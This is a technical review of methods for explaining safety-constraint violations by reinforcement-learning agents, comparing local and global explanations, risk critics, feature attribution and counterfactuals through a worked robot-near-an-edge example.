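# Explaining safety violations by reinforcement-learning agents: local and global methods compared

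## Safety violations and the two kinds of explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward usually measures how well the agent does its task, but it rarely covers everything the designers care about. An agent can therefore earn a high reward and still hit an obstacle or drive over an edge in some runs. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent this by adding a safety constraint, which is a condition the agent must respect while it pursues reward. An event or run that breaks the constraint is called a violation.

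Violations still happen, and someone then has to work out why. The agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, is usually a neural network, and nobody can read the reason for a decision off the network's weights. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply the reason by other means. Most of its methods give either local explanations, which account for one action in one situation, or global explanations, which describe how the policy behaves across the situations the agent encounters.

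### States, actions and a robot near an edge

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, which describes its situation, such as its position and speed, and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves it to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and gives it a reward, which can be negative. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action. A trajectory, or run, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the average return the policy earns starting from that state.

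Suppose a robot stands at a junction J and has to reach a goal. It can take a long route of five steps with no danger on it. Or it can step into a cell E at the edge of a drop, where it has two actions. "Forward" reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and sends the robot over the edge with probability 0.1. "Back" returns it to J. Each step costs 1, the goal pays 10, a fall ends the run, and there is no discount. The two routes are then worth

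$$\text{long: } -5 + 10 = 5, \qquad \text{short: } -2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7.$$

An agent that learns perfectly from this reward will take the short route and fall in one run out of ten. The risk of falling lowers the route's value from 8 to 7, because a robot that falls misses the goal. But the route also saves three steps, which are worth 3, more than the 1 lost to the risk.

The obvious fix is to penalize falling. With a penalty of $F$, the short route is worth $7 - 0.1F$ and the long one is still worth 5, so the choice at J changes only when $F$ exceeds 20, twice the reward for reaching the goal. A designer would probably consider a penalty of 15 severe, but it would leave the number of falls unchanged. The threshold also depends on where the robot is. From E, "forward" is worth $8 - 0.1F$, and "back" followed by the long route is worth 4. With a penalty between 20 and 40, the robot therefore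 avoids E but would still step forward if placed there.

### Recording violations as a separate cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning avoids guessing at a penalty by using a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) takes this model from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The reward stays the same, but a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, records the harm, and the designers set a limit on the cost. For the robot, a fall could have a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0.

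Limiting the average number of falls, instead of penalizing each fall, changes which policy is best. If the limit is 0.05 falls per run on average, the best policy takes the short route in half of its runs and the long route in the other half, for an average return of 6. With a fixed penalty, the robot always takes the short route if the penalty is below 20 and always takes the long route if it is above 20. At exactly 20 the two routes tie, so the even mixture is no better than any other. Many algorithms for constrained problems in effect search for the right penalty. They add the cost to the reward with a weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the weight during training.

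Keeping the cost separate from the reward also helps with explanation. With a fall penalty of 15, the short route is worth 5.5, but that number combines time, missed goals and falls. For this reason, *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a framework for explaining the safety of trained agents, starts from the constrained process. It can then estimate the reward and the cost that follow an action separately, and show whether the task or the constraint favoured that action.

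### Three forms of constraint

Wachi and colleagues count seven common numerical forms of the constraint and also mention constraints written in formal languages. The choice of form matters, as three of them show.

The most popular is a limit on expected cumulative cost. "Expected" here means the average over the policy's runs, with each run weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \xi .$$

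The threshold $\xi$ is the amount of cost that the designers tolerate, and $\gamma_c$ is a discount on later costs. A limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead counts the runs in which something goes wrong at least once:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta .$$

A temporal-logic property is a formula $\varphi$ about a whole run, written with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a safety property as a statement that "something bad never happens". One of its examples forbids all collisions, and another forbids the agent to reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. A single run either satisfies or violates such a formula. Judging a policy also requires specifying how often its runs must satisfy the formula. This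 can be always, or with probability at least $1-\delta$, as in *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), a method for training a policy under a bound on violations. A formula can also express order and timing, which a list of bad cells cannot, as in "do not enter E until the wheels have stopped slipping".

One inequality ties the first two forms together. The probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability of being in one at that step. That sum is the expected number of unsafe visits. So a cap on expected visits, without a discount, is also a cap on the probability of any visit, as Wachi and colleagues show. The reverse does not hold. Take a robot that wavers. At J it picks the long route or E with equal probability, and at E it always turns back. Half of its runs never touch E, a quarter enter once, an eighth enter twice, and so on, which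 comes to one entry per run on average. Suppose the designers treat E itself as unsafe:

| Constraint on entering E | The wavering robot | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.6 entries per run on average | 1 entry | No |
| Probability of entering at all at most 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| "Never enter E", required of every run | Half of the runs enter | No |

A policy can also pass the cost limit and fail the probability limit, which is the more worrying mismatch. Suppose a policy ends half of its runs in a collision, always at step 20, and each collision has a cost of 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a collision at step 20 counts for only about 0.12, so the expected cost is about 0.06 and the policy passes a limit of 0.1. Cloete and colleagues give a related reason for abandoning the constrained process: it caps an expected discounted cost, whereas many applications need a bound on the chance that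 a run violates the constraint. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train humanoid robots and drones, also stress that the two forms of limit are not equivalent, though a suitable choice of cost can make the cumulative limit imply the probabilistic one.

The forms sometimes coincide. A fall ends the robot's run, so each run contains at most one fall, and the short-route policy's expected cost and fall probability are both 0.1. The forms also agree when the tolerance is zero. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds its cost from the formula, so that an episode has zero cost exactly when none of its states violates the formula.

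What needs explaining depends on how the safety requirement is defined. The robot that splits its runs between the two routes falls in one run out of twenty. A limit of 0.05 expected falls permits this, so an engineer who treats one of those falls as a malfunction will look for a fault that isn't there. Under the formula "never fall", the same fall shows that the policy is unacceptable.

### Whether a policy violates the constraint, and why

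Whether and how often a policy violates its constraint depends on both the policy and its environment. Fixing the policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, because no choices remain. If a model of the environment is known, model checking can compute the probability of a violation directly. Otherwise, one can estimate it by running the policy many times and counting the violations.

Counting violations takes many runs. The short-route robot has about a 35% chance of getting through ten runs without a fall. Cloete and colleagues use a standard bound: if all $N$ independent runs satisfy the property, then with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$ the probability of a violation on a new run is at most $\epsilon$. Claiming a violation probability of at most 5% with 95% confidence therefore requires 59 runs without a violation.

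None of this explains the robot's behaviour. The figure would be 10% whether the robot could not see the edge, had never encountered E in training, or had weighed the fall against saving three steps. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to explain recurrent behaviour, lists three possible causes of failures in learned agents: too little information about the environment, poor generalisation to unfamiliar situations, and incentives that make the behaviour inevitable. The robot's behaviour results from its incentives.

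A "why" question can also be ambiguous. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, Rachum and colleagues point out that people who ask why P happened usually mean why P rather than Q, so the answer depends on Q. If the question is why the robot took the short route rather than the long one, the answer is that 7 is more than 5. If the question is why "forward" at E is dangerous when "back" is not, the answer concerns the edge, not the rewards. If the question is why the robot fell on this run after nine safe ones, the answer is bad luck. The policy did the same thing all ten times, so no account of the agent's decision-making can explain the difference.

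Rieder and colleagues distinguish between the kinds of explanation in the robot's first two answers. They observe that much earlier work explains why an agent's decisions are best for its expected reward. Their own method explains the decisions of a shield, a component that blocks actions whose risk is too high, by showing why certain actions are unsafe. Both kinds of explanation are legitimate, but someone who gets one while wanting the other may choose the wrong repair. For example, a designer told only that the edge is dangerous would not know that a penalty of 15 is too small.

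### Local and global explanations

In a 2020 survey, Puiutta and Veith sorted explanations of reinforcement learning with a scheme already used for classifiers, programs that assign inputs to categories. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), they call an explanation local if it explains the agent's choice of an action and global if it describes the agent's policy as a whole. For safety violations, a local explanation describes why the agent took a particular action in a particular situation, and a global one describes how, where and how often the policy breaks the constraint.

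For the robot at J, a local explanation might compare the values of the two routes, 7 and 5, perhaps with an estimate of the risk of each. A global explanation would be that the policy always goes through E and always steps forward there, that E is the only place where the robot can fall, and that it falls in 10% of its runs. The global explanation gives the rate and place of the falls, which the values 7 and 5 do not, but someone who had only the global explanation could still believe that the robot fails to detect the edge.

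Some faults show up only across many decisions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays one particular song for 10% of all requests. The operators would urgently want an explanation, but each single choice of the song is unremarkable, so a local method has no unusual decision to explain. Rachum and colleagues consider explaining the entire policy too broad, because most of what the recommender does is fine. They propose defining the suspect behaviour as a number computed from the policy's action probabilities and explaining why that number is high. For the robot, the number could be the probability of "forward" at E, which is 1, but not the rate of falls, because their definition deliberately leaves out the consequences of actions. They analyse how three existing explanation methods could be adapted but have not built their own.

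This suggests that explaining the policy over a chosen set of states, such as those that matter for one safety property, could be a middle ground between local and global explanations. Such explanations are called semi-global here.

The field has no agreed classification. Puiutta and Veith classify explanations by timing as well as by whether they are local or global. An intrinsic explanation comes from a policy that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, and a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. *TREX* (2026), on agents with several objectives, still calls this scheme commonly used. Other surveys sort methods by whether they point to features of the state, to the training process or to long-term behaviour. The categories also overlap. A decision-tree policy explains any single action through the branches that lead to it, and it also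 describes the whole policy. Saulières classes such trees as policy explanations, reasoning that the readable policy is the main product and the explanation of an action follows from it.

His own scheme classifies methods by what they explain and how. A method can explain the policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Among the works he reviewed, with a cutoff of 2024, he counts 176 that explain the policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence. He suspects that the gap comes from the field's habit of borrowing from methods for explaining classifiers, which have single decisions and a whole model but no sequences of interactions. The gap is a problem for safety because a fall, a collision or a violated temporal formula happens during a sequence, often several steps after the action that made it likely.

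Few methods for explaining reinforcement-learning agents address safety. Saulières surveys more than 250 papers, most of which explain how agents pursue reward. The exceptions include two methods from 2021. Davoodi and Komeili's method estimates how much each feature of a state contributes to reaching risky states, and the method by Stefik and colleagues compares runs by the types of risk in them. Shefin and colleagues therefore overstated the gap when they wrote in 2025 that no existing method explicitly explained how an agent keeps or violates safety constraints. Saulières lists model checking, the most direct way to test a policy against a safety property, among the neighbouring fields that explainability researchers should look at more.

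## Explaining one action by its expected reward, its risk and its inputs

A local explanation often compares the action an agent took with another it could have taken. For the robot at J with a fall penalty of 15, the comparison is 5.5 against 5, which doesn't show what the penalty contributed. One way to find out is to break each number into parts.

### Splitting the reward into parts

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping a separate account for each type of reward. The environment reports each type $k$ on its own, and the agent learns a value $Q_k$ for each. The parts add up to the ordinary value of the action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on:

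$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_k Q_k^\pi(s,a).$$

Subtracting the parts for one action from the parts for another shows which types of reward favour which action. For the robot at J, with the penalty of 15:

| Reward type | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| Goal | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Falls | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 5 | +0.5 |

Some agents have ten or more reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined, and then the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary. For the robot, the 3 points of saved time outweigh the other two rows in the table, and falls are the larger disadvantage. The explanation is therefore that the robot accepts falls to save time. Only a penalty above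 20 changes the choice, because the falls row has to grow from 1.5 to more than 2.

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the method on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent loses 100 points for crashing a spacecraft and gains 100 for landing it safely. The agent also loses points for using fuel and receives shaping rewards, which are small rewards for flying slowly, staying upright and approaching the pad. Near the pad, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the explanation listed speed and distance to the pad instead. They concluded that the agent acted almost entirely on the shaping rewards. That may be right, but these agents landed consistently. If a safe landing follows either action, the expected crash penalty is the same for both and cancels out when their expected rewards are compared. The crash penalty can therefore contribute little to the explanation because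 neither action is dangerous, even if the agent does take crashes into account.

Each part is also accurate only if the algorithm assumes the right future actions when computing it. An earlier algorithm, HRA, updated each part as if the agent would afterwards act to maximise that part alone. In a small grid world with gold and treasure, the agent stopped in the cell beside the treasure and pushed against a wall until the run ended. Its value for gold included gold it could still collect, so every action that kept the run going looked better than taking the treasure and ending it. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the next action that is best for the total. They prove that each part then converges to its correct value for the optimal policy, provided the values are stored in a table rather than a neural network.

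The method's main limitation for safety is that it can only split what the reward contains. Without a fall penalty, the robot's table has no row for falls, and the danger shows up only as a goal worth 9 instead of 10. Shefin and colleagues raise this objection when they present xSRL. Many safe agents handle safety through a separate objective, or through a separate policy that takes over from the task policy. When a separate policy takes over, the task reward may not have influenced the action that needs explaining.

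### Two critics for a finished policy

The local part of xSRL leaves the policy as it is and trains two critics, which are networks that predict the long-run consequences of an action. One estimates the task value, the reward expected after an action if the agent then follows its own policy. The other estimates the policy risk, which is the safety cost expected under the same assumption:

$$Q_{\text{task}}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma_{\text{task}}^{\,i}\,r_{t+i}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big],$$

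$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\,c_{t+i}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and the two discounts $\gamma$ need not be equal. Mathematically, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is what reward decomposition would compute for a reward type that has zero weight in the total. Training the critics requires recorded steps and the action the policy chooses in a given state, but not the policy's weights, so the method applies to any fixed policy. xSRL can reuse the task-reward critic that many agents already have.

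Nobody has to wait for the end of a run to train the risk critic. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action, a cost and the next state $s'$. The policy supplies the action $a'$ it would take in $s'$, and the critic's own estimate for that pair stands in for the rest of the run. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, a method for safe robot learning that Shefin and colleagues build on, give the usual target for costs of 0 or 1:

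$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

Training then reduces the squared error $\tfrac12\big(\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)-y\big)^2$. The factor $(1-c)$ drops everything after a violation, because the violation ends the run.

Suppose the robot's critic starts with an estimate of zero for every action and there is no discount. One in ten steps "forward" from E has a cost of 1, so the estimate for that action rises to 0.1. Entering E from J has a cost of 0, but the target for that action now includes the 0.1 at E, so its estimate also rises to 0.1. The estimated risk spreads backwards in this way from the fall to the decisions that led to it.

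The preprint and the published version of xSRL both print a different target, which contains only the expected estimate for the next step and omits the immediate cost and the discount. A critic that returned zero for every action would match that target perfectly, even when the robot hit something, so anyone reimplementing the method from the printed loss would get a useless critic. The omission is probably a slip in the write-up, since Shefin and colleagues describe the target as the right-hand side of their formula for $Q_{\text{risk}}$, which includes both.

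The training data matter as much as the formula. If a robot always steps forward at E, its data contain no examples of what happens after "back", and a good agent's data contain few collisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues had the same problem when explaining actions by parts of the reward, because the explanations need accurate values for actions the agent does not prefer, and the agent must explore a fair amount to learn them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples of violations by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. This gave them 8,000 steps, 778 of which contained a violation, for a navigation task that Shefin and colleagues also use.

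### When the risk is a probability

If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the run ends at the first violation, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, then the policy risk equals the probability that the run will end in a violation. If costs can recur or differ in size, the policy risk is only an expected total cost and can exceed 1.

A discount below 1 makes the risk estimate harder to interpret, because it mixes how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. Thananjeyan and colleagues set $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 0.65 in the navigation task and treat an action as unsafe if it scores above 0.2. A certain collision four steps ahead then scores $0.65^4 \approx 0.18$ and counts as safe, while a one-in-four chance of an immediate collision scores 0.25 and counts as unsafe. In their maze, where the discount is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15, a certain collision three steps ahead also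 counts as safe.

They used such short horizons because raising the discount factor helped the critic detect danger earlier but eventually spread high risk estimates so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. A short horizon is a sensible compromise for a controller that needs to intervene just in time, but it can make an explanation misleading, because the decision that made the collision unavoidable may have a low risk score.

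The critic's output can also look more like a probability than it is. Thananjeyan and colleagues' network restricts its estimates to between 0 and 1, with or without a discount. They also train two copies of the critic and use the higher estimate to avoid underestimating danger. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe autonomous driving, lets a run continue after a violation but keeps the factor $(1-c)$ in the target because this factor caps the critic's value. The estimate then covers only the first violation. A risk of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the discount, the costs and what ends a run.

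### What the critics show about the robot

Take the policy that always chooses the short route and always steps forward at E. Falls have a cost of 1 but no penalty in the reward, and neither critic discounts. Perfectly trained critics would give these values:

| State and action | Task value | Policy risk |
|---|---|---|
| J, short route | 7 | 0.1 |
| J, long route | 5 | 0 |
| E, forward | 8 | 0.1 |
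| E, back | 6 | 0.1 |

At J the explanation works well. Someone reading the two rows can see that the reward favoured one action and the constraint the other.

At E, "back" has the same risk as "forward", even though it cannot send the robot over the edge, because policy risk assumes the agent's own future behaviour. After turning back, this robot would take the short route again, return to E and step forward. The task value of "back" is therefore 6, which is the 7 for the short route minus the penalty for one step. A robot that turned back and then took the long route would never fall, but an engineer could conclude from the table that turning back is pointless. The minimal risk, which is the probability of a violation if only the safest available actions follow, is 0 for "back" and 0.1 for "forward".

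Neither kind of risk is wrong. Policy risk correctly shows that changing only this action would not prevent the fall, but it doesn't identify "forward" as the dangerous step. Discounting would separate the two actions, but only because the fall after "back" comes two steps later, which is a poor reason to rate "back" as less risky. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.65$, "back" scores about 0.04 and "forward" still scores 0.1.

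xSRL uses the same critic to pick out the states that deserve attention. Shefin and colleagues call a state $s$ safety-critical if the policy chooses at least one action $a$ there for which

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s,a) > \epsilon_{\text{safety}}.$$

With a threshold of 0.05, both J and E are safety-critical. With a threshold of 0.15, neither is, although the robot falls just as often. The definition also counts only actions that the policy chooses. Suppose another robot always takes the long route but would step forward if something pushed it into E. The short route at J has a risk of 0.1 for this robot too, but J is not safety-critical because the robot never chooses that route. This is reasonable for finding where a policy takes risks by itself, but it fits less well when Shefin and colleagues go on to force bad actions on the agent in safety-critical states to look for weaknesses. Their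 list would omit a state where one wrong action would lead to disaster but the agent reliably avoids that action. For policies that pick actions at random, the definition also does not specify how likely an action must be to count as chosen.

The critics describe the consequences of a choice, which can be very useful after a violation, but they do not show what the agent took into account. Shefin and colleagues present xSRL as showing how task requirements or safety constraints influence decisions, but the robot learned from a reward with no fall penalty, and its policy never used the figure of 0.1. A critic trained afterwards depends only on the environment and on what the policy does, so, like the 10% fall rate, it is the same whether the robot cannot detect the edge or accepts the risk to save time.

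Real critics also make errors, and Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments show roughly how often. Their system switches to a backup policy whenever the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, so the share of violations that happen under the backup policy is the share that were preceded by a warning from the critic. In the maze, this share was 83% or 86%, depending on the type of backup policy. In a task with a second robot arm moving through the workspace, it was 55% or 27%. In a test on a physical surgical robot using camera images, it was zero. The warnings that did occur may still have been too late, since the count does not separate late warnings from failures of the backup policy. For the violations without a warning, a local explanation built on the same critic would have shown an acceptable risk just before the violation.

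### Which inputs mattered

A risk estimate also does not show which part of the situation produced it. Feature attribution is meant to identify that part by giving each input a share of the credit for a network's output. For agents that work from images, the result is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image. One common technique blurs a small region and measures how much the agent's output changes. Others cover a whole object with the background colour, or compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

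If the edge stays dark on the saliency map after a fall, an engineer might infer that the robot missed it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely test inferences of this kind. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. One claim described a mistake of the sort that matters for safety, in which the agent supposedly noticed a diver, mistook it for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not "misunderstood" the diver.

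Atrey and colleagues instead derive a prediction from the saliency map and test it by changing the scene. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. According to a well-known claim, trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. A saliency map seemed to support this, because the area around the tunnel was bright. If the agent recognizes tunnels, the bright area should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks in one test, and the bricks, ball and paddle in another. The bright area did not move with the tunnel in either test.

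The experiments changed the game itself. Mirroring the bricks gives a legitimate game position, whereas blurring or masking pixels can create an image that the game could never produce, and a network's response to such an image may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. The result shows that "the agent aims at tunnels" was too general a conclusion, although the first map may still have been right about the pixels the agent reacted to in the first image. The experiments cover two Atari games, but the lesson for accident investigation seems solid. A bright edge on a map is a reason to test whether moving the edge changes what the robot does, and does not by itself explain why the robot fell.

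Shapley values put attribution on a firmer mathematical footing. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the players. In this setting the players are the inputs, numbered 1 to $d$, and $f(S)$ is the network's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. The share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\big].$$

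The share of input $j$ is the average change in the output when $j$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. The shares add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known. An input that never changes the output gets zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the fact that only this way of dividing the credit satisfies these two fairness conditions and two others.

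Suppose the robot's floor can be wet, and that wetness raises the chance of a fall at E from 0.1 to 0.6. On open floor the risk of "forward" is 0. If the four combinations of place and surface are equally common, the average risk is 0.175. Knowing only that the robot is at E raises the estimate to 0.35, knowing only that the floor is wet raises it to 0.3, and knowing both raises it to 0.6. The shares are then

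$$\phi_{\text{place}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.35-0.175)+(0.6-0.3)\big]\approx 0.24,$$

$$\phi_{\text{wet}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.3-0.175)+(0.6-0.35)\big]\approx 0.19.$$

Together the shares account for the rise from 0.175 to 0.6. They would change if wet floors were rarer, because the starting average would change. The unknown inputs can be drawn from situations that match the known inputs, or drawn without regard to the known inputs, which can again produce combinations that never occur. The number of sets doubles with each added input and exceeds a million for 20 inputs, so practical tools approximate the shares.

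The meaning of the shares depends on which output they divide, and Beechey and colleagues criticize earlier work for leaving this vague. They distinguish the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a behaviour explanation divides up a change in the probability of an action, while an outcome explanation divides up a change in the return the agent actually earns. A critic's estimate is a prediction, so the shares of 0.24 and 0.19 explain that estimate, including any error it contains about wet floors.

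*SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, computes Shapley values for $Q(s,a)$, the ordinary value of an action. It enforces safety separately, by removing unsafe actions or replacing them with safe ones, so the agent itself can train without any constraint. When the safety mechanism overrides such an agent, the Shapley values explain only why the agent valued the action. Applying the same formula to a risk critic would come closer to explaining why the action was unsafe.

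The most informative step in explaining an accident may be to compare the attribution of the risk with the attribution of the action. Suppose a robot that cannot sense wetness has learned to step forward at E on every floor. When it falls on a wet floor, wetness has a share of 0.19 in the risk but exactly zero in the choice of action, so the robot did not react to what made the step dangerous. A robot that can sense wetness and maximizes its reward would turn back there, because stepping forward on a wet floor is worth $-1+0.4\times 10=3$ and going back to take the long route is worth 4. On a dry floor both robots step forward, and the critics' estimates cannot be used to distinguish them. Attribution can be used to do so, but only if the comparison includes wet floors. If every recorded run took place on a dry floor, the surface never varies and gets a share of zero for both robots.

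## Explaining a violation by what would have prevented it

After a fall, an engineer will want to know what would have kept the robot on the path. A counterfactual helps to answer this by changing a state, action or training event and comparing the result with what happened. If the robot would have been safe had it turned back at E, then it fell because it stepped forward, in roughly the sense accident investigators give to "because". The claim depends on how the result of the change is determined. Some methods rerun the policy or the training with the change, while others only compare records of runs that happened to differ.

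### Changing the state

The idea came to reinforcement learning from work on classifiers. If a program rejects a loan application, a counterfactual explanation might be that a higher income would have secured the loan. For an agent, the counterfactual is a state much like the real one in which the policy picks a different action. Olson and colleagues (2021) and Huber and colleagues (2023), whose method is called GANterfactual-RL, trained neural networks to generate such states.

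A counterfactual state may look similar to the actual one but be impossible to reach. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that collides with another vehicle. The car would have been safe one lane to the left or right, but a third vehicle occupied the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. The two counterfactual states do not show this. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) explains that the problem arises because an agent's states follow one another in time, whereas a classifier's inputs are independent of each other. Two states that differ in a single feature can therefore be many steps apart.

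Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state. The algorithm starts from the state $x$ that needs explaining and builds a tree of what could happen next. It looks for actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that lead to a state $x'$ where the policy $\pi$ picks the requested action $a'$, and it scores each sequence on three quantities, all of which should be small:

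$$R=n,\qquad F=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(a_i\mid x_i),\qquad S=1-\Pr\big[\pi(x')=a'\big].$$

$R$ measures reachability by the number of steps. $F$ is large if the agent would be unlikely to take those actions. Gajcin and Dusparic call this term fidelity, though it covers only one way an explanation can match an agent. $S$ is the chance that random events prevent the intended result, which RACCER estimates by running the sequence ten times. RACCER chooses the state with the lowest weighted sum of the three as the explanation.

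The probabilities in $F$ can misstate how often the agent takes an action, and they depend on the scale of the rewards. RACCER computes them from the agent's action values with a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. At E the robot's action values are 8 for "forward" and 6 for "back", so "back" gets a probability of about 0.12, although this robot never turns back. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave its behaviour unchanged but reduce that probability to about two in a billion.

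Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds. GANterfactual-RL produced a state for every request, but the policy picked the requested action in only 58% of those states in one world and 46% in the other. The policy always picked the requested action in RACCER's states, because RACCER discards any state where it doesn't. RACCER therefore found nothing for about a quarter of the requests in one world and a fifth in the other, mostly requests for an action that a well-trained agent would never take. RACCER also scored far better on reachability, but the comparison favored it, because GANterfactual-RL was designed by Huber and colleagues for images and any of its states that did not appear in a search tree automatically got the worst score. People who saw RACCER's explanations later predicted the agent's actions slightly better, with 76% correct against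 71%.

Reachability matters if the explanation is meant as advice, but requiring it can exclude states that are useful for diagnosis. For example, the robot that senses wetness steps forward at E on a dry floor and turns back on a wet one. "It stepped forward because the floor was dry" is true, and one can test it by giving the policy the same state with a wet floor. The test is valid even though the robot cannot wet the floor. RACCER might never find this state, or might reach it only after several other features have changed too, in which case the test would no longer isolate the effect of wetness.

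The test also concerns the robot's choice, not the fall. Connecting the two requires running the policy from the changed state to see whether the robot still falls. RACCER instead searches forward from the present state, which doesn't help once the robot has gone over the edge.

Counterfactual explanations can vary state features, but Gajcin and Dusparic's 2022 survey also includes the agent's goals, its preferences among objectives, outside events and social expectations. In their example, a car fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front, and the explanation might be that it would have slowed down if it had preferred safety to speed. The robot's penalty threshold is of this type, since the robot would have taken the long route if the penalty for falling had been above 20. Such claims are harder to check because changing a preference usually means training a new policy. Progress has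 also been slow, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still describes counterfactuals for reinforcement learning as confined to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Changing the actions

ACTER takes the last $k$ actions before a failure and searches for a different sequence, starting from the same state, that avoids the failure. The search needs a simulator that can repeat an episode with the same random events, such as the weather or the behaviour of other cars. ACTER keeps only the sequences that avoid the failure in that exact repeat. Among these, it favours sequences that change few actions, change them only slightly, change recent ones, and would also avoid the failure under different random events.

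The preference for recent changes follows how people think about accidents. It is true but unhelpful that a car would not have crashed if it had never entered the street. If $a_{n-i}$ is the action taken $i$ steps before the failure and $a^*_{n-i}$ is its replacement, the penalty for early changes is

$$\frac{2}{k(k+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\;\mathbf 1\big[a_{n-i}\neq a^*_{n-i}\big].$$

The published formula omits the factor $i$, so the age of a change makes no difference. The omission is probably a misprint, because the fraction in front scales the largest possible total to 1 only if $i$ is included.

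These preferences conflict, so ACTER uses an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, that repeatedly mutates and recombines sequences. It drops a sequence only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The user gets several options, such as braking earlier or changing lanes.

The robot example shows why a repeat with the same random events is not enough. Suppose the robot falls at E because of one unlucky slip. If it instead steps back, enters E again and then steps forward in the repeat, the slip no longer coincides with the dangerous step, and the robot will probably reach the goal. The new sequence is then valid, but going back once before crossing does not make a fall less likely in general. Under fresh random events, the new sequence and the original each avoid a fall 90% of the time, while the long route always avoids one.

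A robustness score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of the original actions. Gajcin and Dusparic report an average score of 0.85 for ACTER on a simulated highway, against 0.61 to 0.76 for simpler methods, but they don't report a score for the actions that led to the crashes. Validity, as they define it, also depends only on the state at the end of the sequence, so a sequence that delays a crash by one step would count as valid.

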